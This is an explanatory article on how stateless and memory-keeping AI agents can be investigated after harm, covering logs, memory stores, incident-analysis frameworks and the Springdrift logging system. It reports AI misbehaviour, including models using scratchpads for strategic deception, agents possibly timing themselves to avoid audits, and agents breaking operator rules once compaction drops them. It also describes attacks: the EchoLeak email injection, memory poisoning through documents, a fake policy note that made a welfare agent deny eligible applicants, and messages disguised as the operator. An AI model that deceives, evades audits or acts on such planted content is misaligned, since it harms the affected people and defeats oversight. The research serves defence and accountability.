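# Stateless AI agents and accountability for what they did

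## What stateless agents forget and what investigators need

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's payment system, so it can take actions over many steps. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and uses the agent, and the provider is the company that runs the underlying model. Some agents keep notes between sessions, but a stateless agent has information from earlier sessions only if someone supplies it.

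Operators have good reasons to want stateless agents. A blank start keeps one customer's data out of the next customer's session, and an instruction that an attacker slipped in is less likely to last into later sessions. But when an agent does damage, somebody has to work out what it did, for whom and why. Investigators would first ask an employee who had done the same thing. An agent that kept nothing can't answer, so they have to rely on what other people and systems recorded.

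### How software gives a model its history

A language model takes in a block of text, its context, and produces more text. Each call to the model leaves it unchanged, so the next call starts from the same place. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that each text generation request is "independent and stateless". In *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, the developer crowecawcaw compares a model to a pure function in programming, which works only from its input, and calls the continuity of a conversation an illusion created by the agent software.

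Chat software makes up for a model's lack of memory by resending the whole conversation with each new message. If a user asks a chatbot for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the software sends the model the request, the joke and the question together, because the question makes no sense alone. With an agent, the software also sends the results of tool calls, such as the files the agent opened, the web pages it fetched and the bank's reply to a payment request. Providers can store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer sends only the newest message, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input on every call.

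Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says that the earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from Claude. A developer can write a synthetic reply and send it as though the model had produced it. So if an investigator finds a context in which the model appears to have written "the manager approved this payment", that does not prove the model wrote it. To prove that, the investigator needs a separate record of what the model returned on each call.

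Memory that lasts longer than a conversation works the same way. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes it as a loop in which the agent writes information to a store, manages the store and reads parts of it back. For example, according to Anthropic, each session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with a fresh context, into which the software loads instruction files that the user wrote and notes that the agent wrote in earlier sessions. Without those files, the agent would no longer appear to have experience of the project.

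### Five places where the history can lie

Information about an agent's past can survive in five places, and a reset affects each differently. People use "reset" to mean either emptying the agent's context or restoring its computer environment to an earlier state, which causes some confusion.

| Place | What it holds | After a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Instructions, earlier messages and tool results for the current call | Gone |
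| Persistent memory | Notes and files meant for later sessions | Stays, unless the operator deletes it too |
| Working environment | Files, programs and half-finished work on the machine the agent uses | Stays if only the context goes; gone if the operator restores the machine |
| Operator's logs | Transcripts of runs, tool calls, approvals | Stay, if they sit outside the working environment |
| Provider's logs | The provider's own copy of inputs and outputs, if it keeps one | Stay until the retention period ends |

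Claude Code's /clear command empties the agent's context. According to an Anthropic help page, it wipes the conversation history but keeps project memory. The earlier session also remains in a transcript file on the user's disk, and Anthropic says in its documentation that the user can reopen it. The agent in the new session has none of the old session in its context, but its operator still has the messages, tool calls and results, at least until the software deletes old transcripts.

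The condition attached to the operator's logs in the table comes from a design mistake. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of a service that runs agents for customers. The engineers had put the session log, the program that calls the model, and the space where the agent ran its code into one container, a sealed-off software environment. When a container failed, the session was lost. A container that had only stopped responding was still hard to examine, because it often held user data as well. The engineers then moved the session log outside the container and made it a record that the software can only add to. A replacement program can now pick up from the last event.

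A context can also lose its history without a reset. When a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The engineers note that the removed messages can be recovered only if something stored them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents keep state outside the model, makes the same point about partial plans and working hypotheses, which disappear when the context resets or the process stops.

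An agent's persistent memory is an imperfect record of what it did. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the agent can create, edit, rename and delete its own memory files, which sit in storage that the operator controls. The software warns the model that its context might be reset at any moment, so the model has reason to record its progress for the next session. But a developer may well have told it to keep the folder tidy and delete files that are no longer relevant to the job, and those files may contain what an investigator needs. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, a separate audit log of every change that lets a developer trace a memory to the agent and session it came from. Developers can also redact content from this history, so it may be incomplete.

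### Five questions after a wrong payment

In a hypothetical case, a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On Tuesday the agent sends $4,200 to the wrong account, and on Friday the real supplier rings to ask where the money is. The firm needs to know what happened, which run of the agent made the payment, who authorised it, what the model had in its context at the time, and why it paid.

To establish what happened, investigators can get the amount, the time and the receiving account from the bank, but not the steps that led to the payment. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a log that merely registers an action from one with enough detail to reconstruct it. A line reading "payment tool called" counts as coverage, but it is of little use without the account number and the bank's reply. The paper also describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs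 into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. Someone who has only the final email cannot tell whether the agent sent it without difficulty or found a way round the rules. The $4,200 payment could also have followed failed attempts.

To find the run that made a payment, the firm needs a session identifier recorded with the payment. If a dozen of its agents share one bank login, the bank's record identifies only the login.

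Authorisation is harder to establish because the instruction may have been passed along several times. Nian and colleagues describe a log that names the agent that made a call but not the agent that asked for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for calls that carry valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a human authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. It infers that, if the survey is representative, about three quarters of deployments lack this kind of accountability. That inference stretches the figure, because the survey counted organisations, and a firm that can trace its agents in nine systems out of ten would still fall outside the 28%. Even a traceable permission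 may have lapsed, so *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) includes both who delegated the authority and when it expires in its list of questions for a consequential action.

Suppose the firm also requires prior approval for any payment above $1,000. Nian and colleagues point out that checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log is insufficient to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and that field is missing from every recorded step relevant to the rule, no verdict is possible, however many other events the log contains. The firm therefore couldn't determine whether the agent complied if its log omitted the approval field from every relevant step.

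The context is the evidence most easily lost. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count the assembled context among the evidence that exists only briefly and that systems rarely save, and they advise investigators to start with the most volatile evidence they can get. Keeping the supplier's invoice is not enough, because the software may have cut it short before the model received it, or put an email with different bank details beside it.

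That leaves the reason for the payment. On Friday the bookkeeper can type "why did you pay this account?", but a stateless agent receives the question with nothing from Tuesday, so any explanation it produces is guesswork. Running Tuesday's input again may help, but it may also give a different result, because a model's output is partly random and a provider can update the model without announcing it. How much investigators can learn also depends on who they are. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a scenario in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match logs, prompts and tool calls but cannot look inside the model. The provider can check whether corrupted training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator has only the outputs and must infer the cause with much less confidence.

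### Matching evidence to causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of that last question, using a method borrowed from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and include training data and feedback, learning methods, the standing instructions in the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between model, user and tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page containing malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible failures in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking or misreading something, choosing a bad course of action, or carrying out a good one badly. The paper uses "cognitive" as an analytical label and does not assume that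 the agent has a human-like mind. System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which comes just before the harm.

They then ask what information would expose each cause, and arrive at three kinds.

Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component. System prompts and scaffolding logs can reveal system factors, while user prompts and outside text such as web pages can reveal contextual ones. The model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can provide evidence of system, contextual or cognitive factors. In the invented payment example, the log might contain an email with false bank details (contextual), code that dropped a digit from the account number (system), or reasoning that confuses two suppliers with similar names (cognitive).

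System documentation and access covers model documentation, logs of changes between versions, the exact version and settings in use, and, in serious cases, access to the model itself. The documentation and change logs are relevant to system factors, while the settings and model access mainly let investigators re-create the incident. Operators seldom have all of this. When an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem.

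Tool information covers which tools the agent had, their versions, permissions and state, and any errors they returned. It exposes contextual factors, and some of it never enters the activity log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web browser. The log consists of snapshots of the current session, so it may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier one. Because the browser keeps that choice, an agent with no memory can still act under conditions set in a previous session.

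Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what goes into an incident report and what a company keeps in case investigators ask for it. A report could include a redacted log, the model version and a description of the tools. The developer or operator would keep the complete log for a default period, or longer if an investigation needs it. The default would itself be longer where mistakes are more likely or could do more harm. They give financial decisions and access to users' accounts as examples, which would include the firm's payment agent.

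Ezell and colleagues work through one case, EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that security researchers reported in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could get the assistant to reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues can tell from public information that the scaffolding failed to filter the email, and that the email was the contextual trigger. They cannot tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would want the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning.

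The case is good evidence that public accounts of an incident leave out too much, but weaker evidence that the full logs would settle the matter, because nobody outside Microsoft could test that. Ezell and colleagues concede that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions. So a reasoning trace from Tuesday in which the model accepts the new bank details would be a strong lead but not proof.

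### Additions for agents under attack

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., September 2026) covers incidents in which somebody has compromised the agent. Two editorial authors combined the views of 23 experts from universities and industry into a list of what a security report should contain. They describe the earlier framework as one for incidents outside security. This slightly understates its scope, since its main example, EchoLeak, is a security vulnerability, but they do identify three things it leaves out.

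The first is a record of what the agent read from memory and what it wrote there, which Pustozerova and colleagues want so that investigators can detect tampering. Under the 2025 framework, a complete log would already contain the text of a stored note, because the note reaches the model as input. It would not necessarily contain the session, weeks earlier, in which the note was written or altered. In memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false content in memory, the attack happens in that earlier session. So they ask for a version number for each memory source, or a full copy where the agent can write to it. They warn that a retention period can run out before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker planted gradually.

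They also ask for the chain of delegation and the trust boundaries between components. The record should show whether the agent was using a particular person's permissions or its own identity, and where the original instruction came from. Their third addition, for systems of several agents, is a record of which agents took part and what messages they exchanged, since each agent may have worked as intended while the combination caused the harm.

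Throughout the list, they distinguish what the design allowed from what happened. An agent may have had access to twenty tools but used only two, or had permission to act alone but waited for human approval. Since an attacker's text may be in the context only briefly, they also want the full context stored in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The list is expert judgement, and nobody has yet tested it on a real investigation. Pustozerova and colleagues call it preliminary and leave open which items should be compulsory. Some items are risky to log, such as the authentication tokens that the agent used, because an attacker who stole the log could use any that still worked. A compromised agent might also tamper with the logs, and an attacker could cause an incident just to get confidential details into the report that follows.

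### The payment under four arrangements

The invented payment has four possible cases, depending on whether the agent has memory and whether there are logs. "Logs" here means a complete record of the kind Ezell and colleagues describe, including approvals, stored where the agent cannot change it. The example assumes that the provider kept no copy and that the bank has its own record in all four cases.

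| | Operator keeps logs | Operator keeps no logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has persistent memory** | What happened, which run, who authorised it, what was in the context: answerable, including any notes loaded on Tuesday. Why: in part, with notes from earlier sessions as a further possible cause. | What happened: amount, time and account, from the bank. Which run, who authorised it, what was in the context: only as far as the agent's notes happen to cover them, with little to check them against. Why: perhaps a lead. |
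| **Agent is stateless** | What happened, which run, who authorised it, what was in the context: answerable. Why: in part, from Tuesday's inputs, actions and written reasoning. | What happened: amount, time and account, from the bank. Who authorised it: only what staff recall or have in their own files. Which run, what was in the context, why: not answerable. |

When an agent has both memory and logs, the firm has to check the date of each version of the memory. The agent may have revised its notes on Wednesday and Thursday, so the memory folder the bookkeeper opens on Friday can differ from the one the agent read on Tuesday. If the log holds Tuesday's version, the firm can compare the two. The firm may also have to go back well before Tuesday, to the session in which the agent wrote the note.

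An agent with memory but no logs could still help investigators to some extent. Its memory folder might contain a line such as "supplier changed bank details, see email of 3 March", which would lead the bookkeeper to a fraudulent email in the firm's inbox. But the line might also be the agent's mistake or something the attacker wrote, and the bookkeeper couldn't tell which from the folder alone.

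When a stateless agent has logs, the firm has fewer possible causes of an error to check. The model received no notes from earlier sessions, so the cause must lie in the session's inputs, the tools and files the agent used, the software around it, or the model itself. The files are worth checking closely, because a supplier spreadsheet that the agent edited in an earlier session can carry an error forward much as a memory would.

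If the stateless agent has no logs but the provider kept Tuesday's inputs and outputs, the firm could ask for them on Friday and recover much of what the model had in its context, though perhaps not who approved the payment inside the firm. Whether the provider has a copy depends on its retention terms. If the firm had signed up for zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after processing, there would normally be no copy.

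## Proposals and experiments on limiting agent memory

In the payment example, the firm had fewer causes to check when its agent was stateless. Most people who propose limiting an agent's memory want instead to make the agent less likely to do harm. Experiments now support some of their arguments, but others rest on reasoning alone.

### Plans that span sessions

Eric Drexler (2019) proposed an early version of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler suggested thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks for people, rather than as the single powerful system with its own goals that writers had often imagined. A talk of the same title (EA Global, 2018) described such systems as working "in bounded time with bounded resources". Sotala (2020) adds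 bounded results to the definition and gives the example of a translation system, which would still count as a service even if it needed to know a great deal of history and science.

Drexler argues that restricting the information that crosses a system's boundaries limits what the system can do, and that collusion between systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Clearing an agent's memory between tasks is one way to restrict that information. A month-long plan requires some record of its aim and progress, and an agent whose memory is cleared each day keeps neither. Such agents can still improve over time through central training, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars, whose developers pool the experience of many vehicles.

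*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) applies a similar argument to deception. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including what happened, where and when. An agent can tell a simple lie without it, by denying everything. But to deceive people throughout a plan with several stages, it has to keep track of what it has done and what it has told them. An agent with a long memory might also learn when safety audits tend to happen, and avoid them.

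DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers put GPT-4 under pressure to do something illegal in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. This is only indirect evidence for resets, because the scratchpad held reasoning for the current task and clearing memory between sessions would not have removed it.

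Clearing an agent's context also leaves other ways for its state to persist. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026), a study of how to contain AI systems, notes that an idle agent can have no live connection to cut while a job it scheduled earlier is still waiting to run. The study lists six channels through which state can persist, and the agent needs the same channels to do its work. If an operator blocks file writing, the agent can't leave itself a plan, but it also can't save a report that someone asked for. Isolation can fail too. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents shared state despite being isolated.

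### Long conversations

Limits on context are also meant to prevent drift, in which a model gradually starts behaving in ways it would have avoided at the start of a conversation. Microsoft encountered this after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users published long conversations in which the chatbot made threats or declared its love. Microsoft quickly capped conversations at five exchanges each and 50 exchanges a day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It began to relax the cap within days. The episode doesn't show how much of the chatbot's behaviour was due to the length of the conversations.

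*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how an attacker can spread a harmful goal over several harmless-looking messages and use each refusal as a hint for the next attempt. A test that checks one message at a time would miss this. The paper brings together earlier studies and offers no new measurements. DeChant notes that several hundred examples placed in a model's context can override its safeguards, and warns that the episodes an agent recalls from memory might do the same, either by accident or because somebody arranged it.

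### Runs that start alike

Testing is probably the strongest of the arguments that don't depend on an attacker. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, describes the process in two formulas. After session *t*, the software updates the memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Here Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the session before, τₜ is the record of what happened in this one, and U is whatever the memory system does to combine them. At the start of a session, the software retrieves

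cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the user's request and ρ is the retrieval method. For a stateless agent, M is empty every time, so each run starts from the request and whatever standing instructions the operator supplies. With memory, the starting point can depend on every earlier session. Suppose an agent handles ten kinds of job. A tester can try all ten, but after 30 jobs an agent with memory may have come through any of 10³⁰ sequences. Many of those would leave much the same memory, but nobody could check which ones.

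DeChant also argues that nobody can know, before an agent starts work, which memories it will collect or how it will use them. In one example, a household robot sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. Later, when asked to bake cookies, the robot tries to do the same, without understanding that the owner had asked the neighbour's permission to come in.

A blank start removes one source of variation between an agent's runs, and a tester can reproduce it exactly. Runs can still differ because the model's output is partly random and the websites and files the agent works with can change.

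In an online exchange after the Bing cap, a supporter of stateless design argued that large software companies already build services from many small stateless parts because they can test and rely on them. The supporter added that a system that changes itself after testing is no longer the system that passed the tests. The supporter also argued that power-seeking probably needs a running total to increase, such as money earned, and that an agent has nothing to gain in a session without one. A sceptic accepted most of the engineering argument and agreed that statelessness makes safety more of an empirical matter, but doubted that this would be enough. The sceptic expected people to want assistants that remember them, and held that full human-level capability needs memory and the other abilities that build on it.

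The sceptic was right that people would want memory, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all now offer it across conversations. The supporter was partly right about the form it would take, since much of it is readable text stored outside the model. How much state an agent needs for full capability depends on its task. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026), a review, warns that strong isolation between sessions may remove useful context and make an agent less capable. An agent that works on the same software project for months loses far more from this than one that checks one invoice at a time.

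### Personal data

Limiting an agent's memory can protect privacy, because an agent can't reveal what it no longer has. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists two ways memory causes privacy failures: sensitive data builds up over many sessions, and outsiders extract private conversations from the store. Kasneci and Kasneci cite work in which attackers extracted private data from an agent's memory without access to the agent's inner workings. DeChant also worries about people with ordinary access. Someone might use a household robot's memories to spy on the rest of the family, a company might mine them for commercial information, and a government might search them for signs of political organising.

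Resetting an agent's memory keeps customers' data separate, but protects it less from a thief, company or government that can access the operator's logs, because the logs may hold the same conversations. Data protection law also applies to those copies.

### Planted memories

The argument for limiting memory with the most experiments behind it concerns malicious content. When an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, the damage usually ends with that session if the agent forgets everything, but can continue if it saves something from the page. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when the attacker controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant. The attacker has no access to the memory store and plays no part in later conversations.

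The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned preferences, beliefs or the assistant's manner, and in the other 200 it concerned what an agent should do with its tools. For 400 of the pairs, they then put the false memory in a store among harmless ones and opened new sessions without the original document. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the false memory.

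| Model | Stored the false memory: preferences and behaviour | Stored the false memory: agent actions | Acted on it in a related agent task, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

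The storage figures are for assistants that write their own memories. Storage rates were mostly lower when a separate program decided what to save. In later sessions, the software retrieved the false memory for 90–98% of related requests but only 3–18% of unrelated ones, so a planted memory can lie unused until a related subject comes up. From start to finish, the attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations and 3–66% of related agent tasks. The 3% must belong to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored few of the agent-action memories. The attack succeeded on at most 5% of unrelated requests.

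Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the companies' own websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the result shows that real products are vulnerable but not how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

Wiping the memory store between the two sessions would have prevented all of the later effects, because the researchers set up the new sessions so that only memory could carry the attack forward. Clearing only the context would not have helped. Neither reset would undo what an agent had done before the operator noticed.

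Defences short of wiping memory had mixed results. One set of instructions telling the assistant not to save memories from outside documents cut storage on Kimi K2.6 to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to those instructions raised it to 64.6%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against injected instructions only partly address memory poisoning. *AgentCanary* (2026), which planted risks in memory in advance, found most of the models it tested vulnerable and suggests this is because many agents appear to trust whatever they retrieve from memory.

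In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) audited the software around the model. They compared three frameworks for building agents (LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK) against six safety principles, such as checking each action against a policy before it runs. None of the three met any principle by default. One of the principles was memory integrity, which means testing information before the agent saves it to long-term memory. Failing OpenAI's framework on this principle is a little unfair, because it had no memory layer of its own and so had no saved notes to check.

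They then built a simulated welfare agent on LangChain. It approved a claim if the applicant's income was below $40,000 and the household had more than two people. At claim 11 of 40, the researchers inserted one fake policy note into its memory, an instruction to deny applicants from "Region B" with incomes under $30,000. In three runs with a small model, the agent refused every eligible Region B applicant after the note. The wrongful denial rate for the region reached 88.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o made no mistakes without the note, but each got five of the 40 claims wrong with it. Under a more complicated policy with five factors, wrongful denials in the targeted group rose 3.5-fold while overall accuracy held steady, so a manager who watched only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

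Resetting the agent after each claim would have confined the fake note to one decision, with little loss, because a welfare claim doesn't depend on the one before it. But if the attacker had put the note in a policy file that the agent loads at every start, each reset would have reloaded it. Hossain and colleagues instead added a filter that checked each note before the agent saved it, which stopped the wrongful denials caused by the note. The filter looked for patterns such as instructions to deny a particular group, which closely matched this attack, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it would stop attacks its designers hadn't thought of.

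Resetting an agent's memory between sessions does not protect it from false information planted earlier in the current session. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) tested four frameworks and found that such information influenced 67–93% of responses. False information in persistent memory influenced 45–49%, even though the software retrieved it 82% of the time.

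### Rules that disappear from the context

Agents on long jobs can't start afresh every few messages, so their software relies on compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how compaction affects an operator's rules. Each test session opened with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. In one, company policy forbade email to outsiders, and the user asked the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer. Chen graded each session by what the agent tried to do, such as which address it tried to email. The main experiment covered nine tasks and seven models, with 1,323 episodes.

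With the full conversation in context, no model broke the rule. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the models broke it 30% of the time on average, and two of them did so 59% of the time. The violations came from summaries that left out the rule. In a check on five of the models, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when their summary had dropped it and never when their summary had kept it.

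Chen tested whether one model, GLM-5.1, breaks a rule simply because it loses track of things in long texts. The model obeyed the rule when given the full long context, broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted the rule, and stopped breaking it once Chen put the rule back.

Compaction raised violations of rules specific to one organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points. The rise was 6 points for actions that models often refuse anyway, and compaction made no difference for one of these, disabling audit logs.

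These results are stronger evidence against careless forgetting than against resets. A full reset can reload the operator's rules at the start, and Chen found no loss when the rule was in the system message, which the software kept intact. Rules are at risk if they exist only in the conversation or in stored notes. If the bookkeeper types "no payments to new accounts this week" on Monday and the software clears the context that night, the rule is gone on Tuesday. With no rule at all, the seven models took the action it would have forbidden 47% of the time, since many of the requests were ordinary office work.

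Chen's remedy is to copy the rule back into the context word for word after every compaction. This takes about 47 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and it eliminated violations in the main run. The remedy failed 17% of the time when a later message was disguised as coming from the operator and cancelled the rule.

Compaction also affects how investigators should judge a violation. If the rule was still in the agent's context when it emailed the contract, the agent failed to follow an instruction. If the software had already deleted the rule, more of the responsibility lies with whoever built or configured that software. To tell which happened, investigators need a saved copy of the context after compaction.

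### Four principles for safe memory

Although DeChant worries about memory, the same paper argues that it could help people control agents. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, so people might ask the agent to recall and report what it did. People also need an accurate history of an agent's actions before they can explain them. And a government could inspect an agent's memories to check that its owner had kept a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes.

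DeChant proposes four principles to get these benefits at less risk:

- People should be able to interpret the memories accurately, either directly or through reliable summaries and answers to questions.
- Users should be able to add memories and delete them.
- The memories should be in a format that people can separate cleanly from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its memories once it has formed them.

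Readable memories help both people who want agents to remember less and people who want to investigate agents. Memories that can be separated from the rest of the system also help both groups, because an operator can delete them completely or give a copy to an investigator.

DeChant wants users to have complete control over what an agent retains, including the power to delete it. This protects their privacy, but the user may be the person under investigation. In the payment example, a dishonest bookkeeper could delete the episode in which the agent followed the bookkeeper's instructions. An owner who had broken the promise of peaceful use could also delete incriminating episodes before an inspector arrived.

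The ban on editing keeps the agent from tampering with evidence, though DeChant admits that it conflicts somewhat with letting users delete memories. It would also rule out much current practice, including Anthropic's memory tool, which lets an agent rewrite and delete its own files. It would not prevent poisoning, because the false content enters when the agent first forms the memory. The ban would preserve that false memory, which helps an investigator but leaves the agent exposed to it until a person deletes it.

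The principles could satisfy both sides only if they applied to the agent's memory alone, with a separate log that neither the agent nor its user can alter. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) describes a similar design. The design discards an agent's working memory after each run and screens anything the agent tries to keep, but its guarantee holds only if the reset works and nobody can tamper with the logs. People who want less personal data stored would still object to the second copy in the log, and the operator would have to limit who can read it and for how long.

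Few agents have such a log today. *Hearsay* (2026) examined the session records of 16 agent frameworks and rated them by how well someone else could audit them. Fourteen were at the lowest level and the other two were one level higher. Some of the frameworks rewrite or delete their session records in normal operation.

### Copying a poisoned memory before wiping it

If the firm finds a false note in its payment agent's memory, deleting the whole store is the quickest way to keep the note from misdirecting another payment, but it could also destroy the evidence of who planted the note. The text of the note may not help much, because attackers write such notes to look like something the user said. The date of the entry and the session in which the agent wrote it are better clues, because they can lead an investigator to the document the agent was reading at the time.

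Provenance records, which show where each entry came from, also help with repairing a poisoned memory. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, includes a test in which the developers plant 30 false entries in a store and then try to remove them. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of false entries removed and the share of useful memory kept, multiplied by a measure of how well the false entries stay out. A harmonic mean is zero if either part is zero, so a method scores zero if it wipes everything or removes nothing. This scoring reflects a choice to value useful memory, and a firm whose agent had little worth keeping could reasonably wipe everything. Among the methods that tried to save the good entries, the most effective used provenance records. Software that scanned the entries for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact looks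 much like a true one. The developers designed both the format and the test, so other teams would need to repeat the result.

Some clean-up methods remove evidence without anyone deciding to. *MemSecBench* (2026), another benchmark, has a stage where the agent checks its own memory against trusted files and deletes or corrects whatever it confirms as unsafe. In a real firm, the agent would then control the evidence. Hossain and colleagues' filter silently drops any note it rejects, so an operator who relied on it might never learn about an attempted attack.

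Before deleting anything, the firm should copy the whole memory store, including dates, session identifiers and earlier versions, and keep the copy where no agent can load it. Before the retention period ends, it should also save the transcript of the session in which the agent wrote the note.

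## Springdrift: a system built to record every agent decision

Most agent frameworks keep session records too thin for an outsider to audit. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an attempt to build an agent that runs for weeks, remembers its work and keeps enough records for its operator to reconstruct any decision. Brady argues that long-lived agents should not be "stateless tools that happen to persist", so the design is close to the opposite of the proposals for limiting memory. The paper is also useful because it reports several ways the record-keeping broke.

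### Stores, cycle log and snapshots

Springdrift works in cycles, each of which begins when the operator types a message, an email arrives or a scheduled job comes due. The software screens the input for signs of an attack, chooses between a cheaper model and a more capable one, assembles the context and calls the model. It checks each tool call before running it and the finished answer before sending it. Afterwards, a separate process has a model assess what went well and what went badly, and stores the assessment in memory.

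The memory consists of ten stores for things such as what happened in each cycle, facts, emails, planned tasks, and past problems with their outcomes. Each store is append-only: in normal operation, the software adds new lines and never changes old ones. It works out the current state by reading the lines in order. If the agent notes on 3 March that a supplier's account number ends in 4417, and on 20 March that it now ends in 9023, both lines stay in the file. An investigator who reads only as far as 10 March can see that the agent had 4417 stored on that day. In an ordinary notes file, the agent would probably have overwritten the old number.

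The agent doesn't use everything in these files. At startup the software loads only the last 30 days of most records by default. It also gives old facts less weight, using the formula

c(t) = c(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where c(0) is the confidence stored with the fact, t is its age in days and h is a half-life, normally 30 days. A fact stored with confidence 0.8 counts as 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two. The stored figure never changes, so an investigator can calculate what a fact was worth to the agent on any date, but only with the settings in force at the time.

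A separate cycle log records every model call, tool run, safety check and job the main agent hands to a sub-agent. The entries form a tree with the original request at the top, so if a sub-agent sent an email, an investigator can trace it back to the request that led to it. Each entry includes the model's name, the number of tokens, the time taken and any output from the sub-agent. Brady doesn't list the full text of the context among the log's contents. That is a gap, because the software rebuilds the opening part of the context from current memory in every cycle and drops less important items when the text exceeds 8,000 characters. Without a saved copy, an investigator would have to reconstruct that text by running the same version of the software on the memory as it stood at the time.

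Springdrift keeps its settings, memory and logs in one folder under Git, the version-control system that programmers use to track changes to files. It saves a snapshot of the folder every five minutes by default, and it can send copies to another machine. An investigator can restore an earlier snapshot or list what changed between two of them. This matters most for the settings, because people edit them. If someone changed a setting and changed it back between snapshots, Git would have no record of it.

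### What happened over 23 days

Brady ran one copy of the system with one operator for 23 days, and it was in use on 19 of them. The cycle log grew to 24,035 entries. The agent made 3,797 tool calls and used about 10.8 million tokens, and the stores and logs took up only 41.3 megabytes.

To demonstrate an audit, Brady reconstructed a cycle from 28 March using a program that reads the files without connecting to the agent. The cycle began at 11:05:14. The input passed the safety check, and the software judged the request complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over 56 seconds, the system made six model calls and five tool calls. Two of the tool calls wrote to memory and three looked up earlier cycles. The entry for the final response lists 40,756 input tokens and 189 output tokens. Brady calls the cycle fully reconstructable. The published walkthrough supports this for the order of events,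 but it gives only the size of the model's input, not the text.

The logs also failed in ways that would have mattered in an investigation. On 15 March the agent compared two of its own records and found that the previous day's cycle data was missing. Written summaries had survived, but the detailed records had apparently been in working memory and were lost at a restart. On 28 March the agent found cycles marked "pending" with zero tokens, although their tools had run and returned data. The software had not finished closing these records, so the token total for the deployment may be too low.

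The fault the agent found on 21 March is worse for accountability. When a sub-agent used a tool meant for asking the operator a question, its text reached the main agent as though the operator had typed it, and the log recorded it that way. Anyone checking the log to see who had authorised an action could have found a message attributed to the operator that the operator never wrote. Brady confirmed the fault and replaced the tool.

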